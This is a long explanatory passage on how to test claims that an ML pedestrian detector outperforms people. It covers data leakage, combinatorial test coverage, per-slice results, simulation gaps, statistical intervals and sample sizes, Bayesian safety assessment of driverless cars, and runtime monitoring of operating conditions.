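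That percentage amounts to about 45,000 women, because the records covered more than 700,000 people, so a shortage of women may not be the whole explanation. Researchers at the University of Michigan investigated this by rebuilding parts of the model, as described in the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. They used data from 278,813 hospital stays at the VA and 165,359 at their own hospitals. For the most severe kidney injuries, the AUC was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women.

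They then extended the model with data from Michigan, where the numbers of men and women are more even. This largely corrected the difference among Michigan's patients, but among veterans the difference grew slightly, with scores of just under 0.83 for men and about 0.69 for women. When the researchers matched women from the two health systems by their characteristics, the model still did worse for the veterans. They suspect that VA hospitals treat women differently from men, which would change what the records mean. A developer who had only counted the women in the data could have concluded that the problem was solved, but the separate results for women at each health system showed that it remained among veterans.

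### Keeping the verification data from developers

The verification data have to stay secret because, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, developers can nearly always fix a single failure without fixing its cause. If they see that the detector misses a man with a red umbrella, they can add that image to the training data and get a detector that finds him but may still miss the next person with an umbrella.

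When information about test data reaches the model or its developers, the result is called leakage, and it inflates the score. Suppose the detector is right on a share *a* of new images and on every image it has already seen. If a share *ℓ* of the test images leaked into training, its measured accuracy is

(1 − *ℓ*) × *a* + *ℓ*.

If the detector's true accuracy is 90% and 30% of the images leaked, it scores 93%. If people score 92% on the same images, the detector appears to beat them by one percentage point when it is actually two points worse.

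Video makes this kind of leakage easy to cause by accident, because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces long runs of nearly identical images. If developers shuffle the images and set aside a fifth for testing, about 96% of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The developers should instead divide the data by video or, better still, by location. In medicine, the equivalent is to divide by patient. Krause and colleagues did this by making sure no patient in their final test had contributed to the development data.

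Scores can also rise without any test image entering the training data. Imagine 20 detectors that are all truly right 90% of the time. The developers test each one on the same 400 images and keep the best. By chance alone, each score has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points.

If the detectors' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.8% on average, nearly three points too high. Detectors trained on the same data share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero. Choosing the winner on one set and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

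Readers of a study may struggle to tell whether its developers did this. Liu and Chen (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Developing ML for Healthcare*, point out that in machine learning "validation set" usually means the data used to adjust a model, while in medicine it usually means the data used for the final evaluation. They prefer to call the first a "tuning" set. A doctor who reads that a model scored 95% on its validation set should find out which kind it was.

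How separate the testers should be from the developers depends on what the model is for. For a critical use, Hawkins and colleagues suggest verification data from different hospitals and perhaps a separate team or organisation, with a log of how the team kept the data secret. The developers still need some feedback to improve the model. The testers could report that the detector does badly with umbrellas in rain, without handing over the images. But after several rounds of such reports, the developers will have adapted to that set of images, and the testers will need a new one.

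### 240 combinations and 21 tests

To check completeness, testers divide each condition into bands and count the combinations. Suppose the carmaker uses five levels of daylight, four types of weather, three types of road and four speed bands, which gives 240 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that reads road signs, where 43 signs, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. They accept that few practical systems can cover every combination, but they want developers to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

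Software testers often compromise by using pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition. The carmaker's bands form 95 such pairs. Covering them takes at least 20 tests, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of light and weather and each test can include only one. Twenty tests are enough if the combinations are chosen carefully.

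The detector's written conditions complicate this because they forbid speeds above 40 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h. If two of the speed bands are above 40 km/h and one type of weather is the heavier rain, the rule removes 30 combinations and leaves 210, but it raises the minimum number of tests to 21. With only 20 tests, each of the five light levels would get four, each with a different type of weather and a different speed band. The heavier-rain test would have to use one of the two slow bands, leaving one slow test per light level, or five in total, for the other three types of weather. Those three need six slow tests, because each has to occur with both slow bands.

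The table shows one set of 21 tests that covers every permitted pair. Speeds are in km/h. "Narrow" means a road with one lane each way, "island" means a road with a refuge in the middle, and "dual" means a dual carriageway.

| Daylight (lux) | Dry | Mist | Rain up to 2.5 mm/h | Rain of 2.5–7.6 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–5,000 | 20–40, narrow | 40–50, island | 50–60, dual; also 0–20, island | 0–20, narrow |
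| 5,000–10,000 | 40–50, dual | 20–40, island | 50–60, narrow | 0–20, island |
| 10,000–25,000 | 50–60, island | 40–50, narrow | 20–40, dual | 0–20, dual |
| 25,000–50,000 | 0–20, narrow | 50–60, dual | 40–50, island | 20–40, narrow |
| Over 50,000 | 40–50, island | 0–20, dual | 50–60, narrow | 20–40, island |

Each entry needs many clips of different people, and the number is a question for statistics.

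Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. In dim light a camera may need a longer exposure, at 45 km/h the longer exposure blurs the image, and light rain reduces the contrast further. The detector might work under any two of these conditions but fail under all three. The table includes each pair but never the three together. The bands allow 232 combinations of three values, and 21 tests can cover at most 84 of them. If engineers suspect that a particular combination of three causes failures, they should add a test for it by hand.

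The method also can't find a problem in a condition that nobody listed. If the carmaker adds two heights of pedestrian and three degrees of obstruction, the 210 permitted combinations become 1,260, and 21 tests would cover less than 2% of them. The bands can hide failures too. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model of stopping distances that works at all but three points on an evenly spaced grid of temperature, humidity and rainfall values. They recommend collecting more data around those points to find where the unsafe region begins. A tester who had chosen slightly different values might have seen no failures.

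### Scores for each slice

Testing combinations of conditions is of little use if the report then averages the results. The carmaker should report the result for every important slice (a subset of test cases that share a condition) next to the overall result. The figures below are from an invented test with 1,000 pedestrians.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Detector misses | People miss |
|---|---|---|---|
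| Adults, dry | 800 | 16 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| Children, dry | 100 | 8 (8%) | 7 (7%) |
| Adults, rain | 80 | 4 (5%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Children, rain | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 55 (5.5%) |

Overall, the detector misses far fewer pedestrians than people do. A report by weather alone would show it slightly behind in rain, missing 10% of pedestrians against people's 8%, and a reader might put that down to chance. Only a breakdown by both weather and age shows that it misses three times as many children in the rain as people do. Twenty children are too few to be sure of the size of that difference, but enough to justify the carmaker filming more.

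The last column can be calculated only because people watched the same clips as the detector. If the carmaker had compared the detector's results in rain with people's results on dry days, it would have held the detector to a standard that people don't meet in rain either. The people's score would have been 47 misses in 900, or 5.2%, and the detector's 5% for adults in rain would have seemed about equal. When both are tested on adults in rain, the detector's miss rate is 2.5 points lower than people's.

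Tests of human performance on each slice should show the clips in random order, because someone who watches 50 rainy clips in a row will adjust to rain in a way that a driver in a sudden shower cannot. They should include plenty of clips of empty crossings, since people search differently when they expect to find somebody every time. Several people should see each clip from a rare slice, or the human score for children in rain could depend on one tired volunteer.

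Some tasks also require separating the types of mistake. In the comparison of a retinal model with eight specialists, described earlier, Hawkins and colleagues count the urgent cases that the model and each specialist classed as routine. The model made this mistake 13 times and one of the specialists made it 20 times. They draw the narrow conclusion that the model outperforms that specialist for this type of mistake.

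### Filling the rare combinations

Some of the 21 tests will be hard to carry out. Heavy rain in bright sunshine doesn't last long, and it would be wrong to send a child across the road in front of a moving car for a test. There are three main ways to make up for missing tests, and they provide different kinds of evidence.

Targeted collection means filming the missing conditions, with actors on a closed track if necessary. This gives the most direct evidence, because the camera that the car will use records real rain. It is slow and expensive, and actors who know a car is coming may not walk like unsuspecting pedestrians.

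Developers can also alter images they already have. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a cancer model has to cope with X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees, so its developers rotate each image one degree at a time. This is almost exactly what would happen in a hospital. Hawkins and colleagues also describe blurring parts of an image to find out how much dirt on a lens a model can tolerate. Rain is harder to imitate. Software can draw streaks on a dry image, but in real rain the road reflects headlights and people hurry across under umbrellas with their heads down. A detector that fails on the altered images probably has a weakness, but passing doesn't show that it can handle real rain.

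A simulator can produce whole scenes, including a child in front of the car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies on the differences between simulated and real driving tests. According to the review, a simulator that is easier than real driving gives false confidence, and one that introduces its own failures leads engineers to look for faults that don't exist. In some of the studies, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. In others, failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle.

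Most of the research tries to narrow the gap. Some kind of measurement or validation appears in 94% of the studies, but only 61 of the 235 use measures from more than one family, such as image quality and driving behaviour. This limits what a carmaker can learn from them, because a simulator with more realistic images may still not predict which pedestrians a detector will miss.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out where the differences come from. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and ran matching tests in four ways:

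- everything simulated
- a real car that received simulated camera and depth images
- a real car that received real images with virtual objects added
- a real car with real images and real obstacles

The full simulation underestimated how much real driving varies because its physics was too idealised. Putting a real car into the loop corrected much of this, but the images were still artificial, and differences in the images affected the car's behaviour more than differences in its motion. Adding virtual objects to real images came closest to the real tests and reproduced failures that the other two methods did not. These tests used a model car in a laboratory, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a real car on a wet street. But the result counts against testing a pedestrian detector mainly in simulation, because the detector's only task is to interpret images.

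*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that practitioners also find perception particularly hard to test, and a simulator that is good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. Newer simulation techniques reduce the gap but have not removed it.

A simulator's settings don't guarantee that its images match real conditions. If rain is set to 7.6 mm/h, the detector's limit, the images may be easier or harder for the detector than those from a real shower of the same intensity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking whether the simulated rain resembles real rain and whether it affects recognition in the same way.

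A carmaker could make the second check by filming 200 clips in real rain and recreating each one in the simulator. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of the real clips and 20 of the simulated ones, so that both miss rates are 10%. If only five clips are missed in both versions, the simulator has failed to reproduce 15 of the 20 real misses and has produced 15 that didn't happen in the real footage. Chance alone would produce about two matches. Such a simulator might be good enough for estimating the average miss rate, at least in conditions like those of the 200 clips, but engineers couldn't rely on it to find the dangerous scenes.

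If a claim about fog rests on simulated fog, the human baseline should come from simulated clips too. The carmaker should also check against some real footage that the simulated fog makes the task harder, for both people and the detector, by about as much as real fog does.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof. The usual property for an image model is local robustness. Take one image *x*, made up of numbers *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and choose a small limit ε. The proof establishes that

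*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no number differs from the original by more than ε.

No amount of testing can establish this, because even a small ε allows far more images than anyone could ever run.

But few of those images matter to a driver. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a limit of 0.06, which they conclude "does little to inform the user" about rain. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.06 is about 15 steps. A bright raindrop in front of a dark coat can change a pixel by 100 steps or more, which puts the rainy image outside the proof even if most of its pixels have hardly changed. The proof also covers only images close to one original, so an image of another pedestrian needs its own proof. Within that range, the proof shows that the detector's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the original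 image, it will also miss them in every other image the proof covers.

Proofs are more useful when a model takes a few meaningful measurements instead of millions of pixels. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a neural network advises unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. Its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could prove that whole regions of possible encounters contain no inconsistent alerts, and could explain those regions to a pilot.

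For the pedestrian detector, engineers might get closer to this by proving how it behaves under a change described by one number. For example, multiplying every pixel in an image by the same factor *b* makes the whole scene brighter or darker. A proof for every *b* between 0.8 and 1.2 would cover a 20% change in brightness either way, which a carmaker can relate to passing clouds. Rain changes different parts of the image in different ways, so the carmaker would still need to film it.

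## How much evidence the claim needs

The carmaker now knows which conditions to film, but not how many clips of each it needs. That depends on how small a difference it wants to detect and how rare the failures are. A few thousand clips can show whether a detector misses fewer pedestrians than people do. Showing that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do takes at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so engineers also try to use what they knew before the road tests and learned from earlier versions of the car.

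### Intervals for a score and for a difference

In the invented test described earlier, the detector missed 34 of 1,000 pedestrians and people missed 55. Another 1,000 pedestrians in the same conditions would give slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the detector misses a share *p* of *n* independent pedestrians, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that share) is

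SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and the interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. This gives 2.3% to 4.5% for the detector and 4.1% to 6.9% for people.

Although the two intervals overlap, the interval for the difference can still exclude zero, so the carmaker needs to calculate it. If people and the detector had seen separate sets of pedestrians, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 0.92 points. The interval for the detector's 2.1-point lead would then be 0.3 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero.

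In fact both saw the same clips, which allows a narrower interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models case by case, and the same reasoning applies to a model and people. A pedestrian half hidden by a van is hard for both, and a case-by-case comparison cancels out this shared difficulty. Suppose both missed the same 20 pedestrians. People alone then missed 35 and the detector alone missed 14. If *d* is the share of cases that exactly one side got wrong (here 4.9%) and δ is the lead, the standard error is

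√((*d* − δ²)/*n*),

or 0.70 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.5 points. With separate sets, the carmaker would need about 1,750 pedestrians on each side to be as precise.

In a fictional example from Miller, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by about three points on each of two tests, and Galleon wins a third, which has 5,000 mathematics questions, by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's lead is too large to put down to chance, even though counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

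The simple formula is unreliable for small slices. People missed 2 of the 20 children in rain, and the formula gives an interval of −3% to 23% for their miss rate, which can't be negative. The detector missed 6 of the 20. An exact method gives 1% to 32% for people and 12% to 54% for the detector, so the detector could be much worse than people in rain or no different.

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. Miller reports the same problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For the detector, it is safest to treat each clip, or even each location, as a single case.

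Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors are understated by that much, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

### How many people to test

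The intervals so far treat "people" as a single opponent with a fixed miss rate. If the claim is about drivers in general, the carmaker also has to allow for having tested only some of them. Suppose drivers' individual miss rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of four drivers then has a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5 points from this source alone, which gives an interval of about ±3 points. The carmaker must also estimate the spread from only four drivers, which widens the interval to nearly ±5. Showing the same four drivers more clips wouldn't narrow it, but testing 36 drivers would narrow it to about ±1.

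Radiologists have for years planned how many doctors and patients a study needs. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) consider a study that compares two kinds of heart scan, with the same doctors reading both. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve with 80% power, the study needs 170 patients with six doctors, or 213 with five. With three doctors, even 2,000 patients aren't enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four doctors for a conclusion about doctors in general. With fewer, the conclusion should cover only the doctors who took part.

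Many comparisons with AI leave this source of uncertainty out of their intervals. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares 18 language models with people on questions about what characters in stories believe, calculates paired intervals from thousands of items but has only three human evaluations. It acknowledges that its intervals don't cover variation across a broader population. *HugAgent* (2025), which tests how well models predict an individual's reasoning, accounts for part of this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its 54 participants and recalculating the models' scores. People remain clearly ahead on one of its two tasks, but the intervals overlap on the other, and *HugAgent* doesn't claim a difference there.

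### From 1,500 cases to 360,000

Before filming, the carmaker can calculate how many cases it needs. Suppose the detector is right 97% of the time and people 95%. To tell them apart, the number of independent cases on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% level, at which a test wrongly shows a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. With 0.97 and 0.95, the result is about 1,500. Because the difference is squared, detecting a one-point lead takes roughly four times as many cases as a two-point lead.

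If the carmaker repeated the test in each of the 240 combinations of light, weather, road and speed, it would need about 360,000 clips. At ten seconds each, viewing them would take 1,000 hours, even if only one person watched each clip. Testing people and the model on the same clips reduces the number needed. If both are wrong on 1.5% of them, about 970 clips per combination are enough, or about 233,000 in total.

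Repeating a test many times also produces false discoveries. With 240 tests at the 5% level, about 12 would show a difference even if the detector and people were equally good everywhere. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for the total number of comparisons, including any a developer might prefer not to report. The strictest simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 240. The carmaker would then need about 4,000 cases on each side in every combination, or about 950,000 altogether.

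### Ways to manage with less

Few carmakers would film a million clips to support one claim about one component. They can use far fewer, but each way of reducing the number adds an assumption.

The simplest way to reduce the number of cases needed is to pool combinations. If the carmaker merges the four speed bands, it has 60 groups and needs 90,000 cases. This assumes that speed makes little difference to the detector's lead, which is hard to defend if motion blur gets worse above 40 km/h.

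A hierarchical model keeps the combinations separate but lets them share information. It estimates each miss rate partly from that combination's own cases and partly from the average of all combinations, and it relies more on the average where cases are few. In a simple version, the estimate is

(*n* × *p* + *m* × μ)/(*n* + *m*),

where μ is the average miss rate and *m* is how many cases the average counts for. The more alike the combinations are, the larger *m* is. The detector missed 30% of the 20 children in rain, against 3.4% of all pedestrians. If *m* is 60, the estimate for these children falls to 10%. This is sensible if the six misses were mostly bad luck. But the model assumes that children in rain are just another combination drawn from the same range as the rest. If raincoat hoods really do confuse the detector, the calculation has hidden two-thirds of a serious problem.

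The carmaker can also run more tests on the riskiest combinations. Testing 1,500 cases in each of the 12 most dangerous combinations and 50 in each of the other 228 takes 29,400 cases in total. However, engineers must know in advance which combinations are most dangerous, and the unweighted average of the results no longer describes ordinary driving because difficult cases are heavily overrepresented.

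The carmaker could instead make a weaker claim for each combination, that the detector is at most two points worse than people, and claim that it is better only overall. If the detector is truly two points better, supporting the weaker claim takes only about 375 cases per combination. Someone would still have to justify accepting a loss of up to two points where children cross in the rain.

### No failures in *n* trials

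With only 50 cases in a combination, the detector may well miss nobody. Its observed miss rate is then zero, and the standard error formula also gives zero, as if the result were certain. The rule of three provides a better answer. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

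For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Fifty cases without a miss therefore put the upper bound near 6%. If people miss 5%, that isn't enough to show that the detector is as good as they are, and the carmaker would need about 60 cases without a miss. If the detector missed one, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the carmaker would need about 95 cases.

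The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500. If only 150 of them were over 75, the bound for that age group is 1 in 50. The true rates may be far lower than these bounds.

### 275 million miles

In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives this distance as 3 divided by the American drivers' rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

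Even cars exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of failing this test, with at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles are needed when some deaths occur. The fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to show with 80% power that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers are safer. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

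Robotaxi companies now run much larger fleets. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but 11 billion miles would still take 17 years. Differences in the rates of less serious events can be shown sooner, because those events are more common. Showing a 20% lower rate of reported crashes takes 65 million miles. But concluding from this that the cars also kill fewer people requires assuming that deaths fall along with crashes. That assumption would be false for a car that avoids most scrapes in car parks but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian at night.

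The crash rate for human drivers is uncertain too, although Kalra and Paddock treated it as known. They cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer by comparison if a robotaxi company reports every crash, however minor. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. The standard for driverless cars can therefore change while they are still accumulating miles.

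### Which miles count

If a driverless car has covered 275 million miles of dry motorway, that record provides little evidence of how it will perform on wet city streets. The operational profile is the list of conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives in the same city in winter and summer. It may meet the same kinds of scene in both seasons, but rain and darkness are more common in winter, so its overall failure rate can change even if the car itself stays the same.

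If testers have a separate result for each condition, they can recalculate the total by weighting each result by that condition's share of real use. The table shows this calculation for the invented pedestrian test, using a profile for a rainy town where the car often passes schools.

| Slice | Share of test | Share of use | Detector misses | People miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, dry | 80% | 50% | 2% | 5% |
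| Children, dry | 10% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Adults, rain | 8% | 20% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Children, rain | 2% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Total in the test | | | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Total in use | | | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Reweighting removes the detector's lead and makes its total much less certain. The interval widens from about ±1.1 points around the original 3.4% to about ±2.5 points around the new 6.6%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance in the new total comes from the 20 children in rain, whose results now count five times as much. The carmaker should film more children in rain before drawing a conclusion.

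Reweighting can't account for a condition that the test never included, because there is no miss rate to multiply. If fog accounts for 5% of cases in use, as in the earlier example, the detector's overall miss rate could be anywhere from 3.2%, if it misses nobody in fog, to 8.2%, if it misses everybody. More clear-weather clips can't narrow this range. The same problem can occur within a slice. If every clip labelled "rain" shows drizzle, heavier rain remains untested no matter how much weight the rain slice gets.

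### Starting from what engineers already believe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers learn about a car before it reaches the road, from simulations, track tests and analyses of its backup systems. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities with each result. But nobody can say exactly how likely a death rate of 0.3 per 100 million miles is compared with 0.4, and when failures are rare, such details of the prior can determine the answer.

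Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. An assessor might be 90% sure before road testing that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a hundredth and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit the assessor wants to show the car meets. A car just above the limit is the hardest unsafe car to detect because it can drive a long way without a death.

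For driving without a death, their theorem gives approximately

*n* = ln[(*c*/(1 − *c*)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (*p* − ε).

Here *c* is the confidence required, θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and *p* is the limit. The results below are for *c* = 95% and *p* equal to the human rate.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
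| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 90% and 10%, and the 50% figure follows from the formula. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts at 90% needs only a quarter as many, but those 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only to 95%. The starting belief is also very strong. An assessor who was 90% sure only that the car is twice as safe as people would need about 137 million miles. The method is therefore most useful where there is good independent evidence for the prior, such as a backup braking system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means.

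A single death can cancel this reduction in required miles. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with the 90% belief needs about 186 million miles without a death. With one death, the requirement rises to 3.9 billion. Under the worst-case prior after a death, a good car would have only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so the death is strong evidence that the car isn't good. The 10¹⁵ is Zhao and colleagues' guess at the best that vehicle technology could achieve. If it were 10¹², the requirement would be about 2.2 billion miles. Assessors should therefore vary such inputs and report how much the answer changes.

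The method makes conservative assumptions only about the prior, not about the rest of the statistical model. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) tested what happens when other assumptions fail. They studied a component that decides whether to override a car's planned manoeuvre, and let each outcome depend on the one before. An assessor with any doubt that outcomes are independent gains confidence at first as successes accumulate. But if the run of successes continues long enough, confidence falls, eventually towards zero, because an easy stretch of road becomes a more likely explanation than a reliable component.

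Missing detail in the records can be just as damaging. A log may show that the component failed without showing whether it overlooked a danger or intervened needlessly. An assessor who treats these as one kind of failure can regain 95% confidence after a single failure, given enough further successes. Salako and Muhammad analysed the two kinds separately. In one version of their analysis, which allowed for the possibility that the component never makes one of the two kinds of mistake, the assessor could never regain that confidence. In another version, which ruled this out, the assessor could regain it but needed far more evidence. Failures can also be hard to recognise. If the car brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and may get it wrong.

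### After an update or in a new city

Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant software updates or changes of environment, which is a severe limit for products that change often. Even a fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would cover only about 55 million miles between monthly updates. Retraining can also change a detector in ways that its test score doesn't measure. Moving to a new city changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same, and may add conditions the car has never met.

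According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. Zhao and colleagues looked for something in between. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough there for an assessor with the 90% belief. The number of further miles it needs in a second city depends on how sure the assessor is that the second is no more dangerous:

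- If the assessor is certain, it needs none.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The same figures apply to a new software version that is probably no worse than the old one. Even with 80% confidence, the car needs more miles than it needed in the first city, because the 90% belief about its safety applied only there. For the second city, the assessor has only the comparison between the two. An assessor who also has direct reasons to think the car safe in the second city should include them.

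In their example of winter and summer driving, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the assessor is 80% sure of a very low failure rate in each season and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the summer claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Winter evidence therefore has some value, but much less than the same amount of summer evidence. More winter evidence can raise confidence only so far, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

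That 90% is the weakest part of the example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify it by noting that 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer. This difference is a reason to expect fewer failures in summer, but it doesn't yield a particular probability, and both percentages depend on what the assessor counts as adverse. A list that includes rain and darkness but omits low sun would make summer look safer than it is.

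For a software update, engineers can compare the old and new versions directly by running both on the same stored clips. This is another paired test, so it can detect small differences with relatively few cases. It shows whether the new version misses people the old one found, at least in the conditions the clips cover. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, ask for more than this comparison, requiring the developer to argue that the agreed changes are adequate and correctly implemented and deployed.

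If doubt remains about the cars' safety, a company can limit the harm by starting with only a few. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for this by Bishop and colleagues, in which the company uses its record so far to make a cautious estimate of its chance of getting through the next period without a failure. As failure-free miles accumulate, the estimate rises and the company can add cars. This exposes fewer people to the early risk, but they still share the road with cars that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

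## Checking the conditions during operation

Testing a pedestrian detector by day doesn't show how well it works at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector whose developers assume that cars will use it only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver if it drops below the level specified in the written conditions. The light sensor and its rule form a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the stated conditions hold or whether the model's output can be trusted. The handover is the fallback, which is what the system does when a monitor raises an alarm. Without the monitor and fallback, the carmaker could claim only that the detector outperforms people when it is light.

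The most direct check would be to count the detector's mistakes as the car drives, but nobody is there to supply the right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that this problem is common. Engineers instead watch for changes in the inputs or outputs as signs that performance may have fallen.

### Measuring the conditions

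The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading with a written limit and reports whether the condition holds. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules much more easily than a monitor that has learned from data.

Even a simple rule can react too slowly. The detector's conditions require more than 2,000 lux, averaged over ten seconds so that a passing shadow doesn't trigger a handover. If the car drives from a street at 20,000 lux into an underpass at 100 lux, the average takes about nine seconds to fall below 2,000, and at 60 km/h the car covers 150 metres in that time. A second rule that triggers a handover after half a second below 1,000 lux would cut this to less than 10 metres.

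Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. While running, their parking system feeds readings of light, fog and speed into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that also includes evidence about the model and its data. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. A car could use this to slow down before it reaches a limit, though the estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities that engineers put in.

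Direct measurement fails when no sensor can detect the condition that matters. For example, a light sensor can't detect a carnival costume, and robotaxis have driven into floodwater.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, compares each input with the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple version for their runway detector. It computes four properties of an image: brightness, saturation, the variety of its pixel values and the number of edges. Before operation, the engineers record how each property varies across the training images and set limits at the extremes. The monitor then flags any image with at least one property outside those limits. It can catch a badly blurred image, but a person in a costume may not change any of the four properties enough to raise an alarm.

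More elaborate monitors use the model's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an image. If *e* is the list of features for a new image, μ_c is the average list for training images of class *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary together, the monitor computes

*s* = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*e* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − μ_c).

This is a squared distance to the nearest class, adjusted for the normal spread of the features. A large value triggers an alarm.

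This method can fail because a model learns only the features it needs for its own task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The distance method's area under the curve (AUC) for separating the dogs from familiar images was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training task had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

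*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking a model's internal features. Engineers first identify which meaningful features the model relies on to locate a runway. During operation, a monitor discards any prediction made when those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the model is confident.

### Estimating the model's uncertainty

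A monitor can also raise an alarm when the model's highest score for a possible answer is too low. Some developers instead train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

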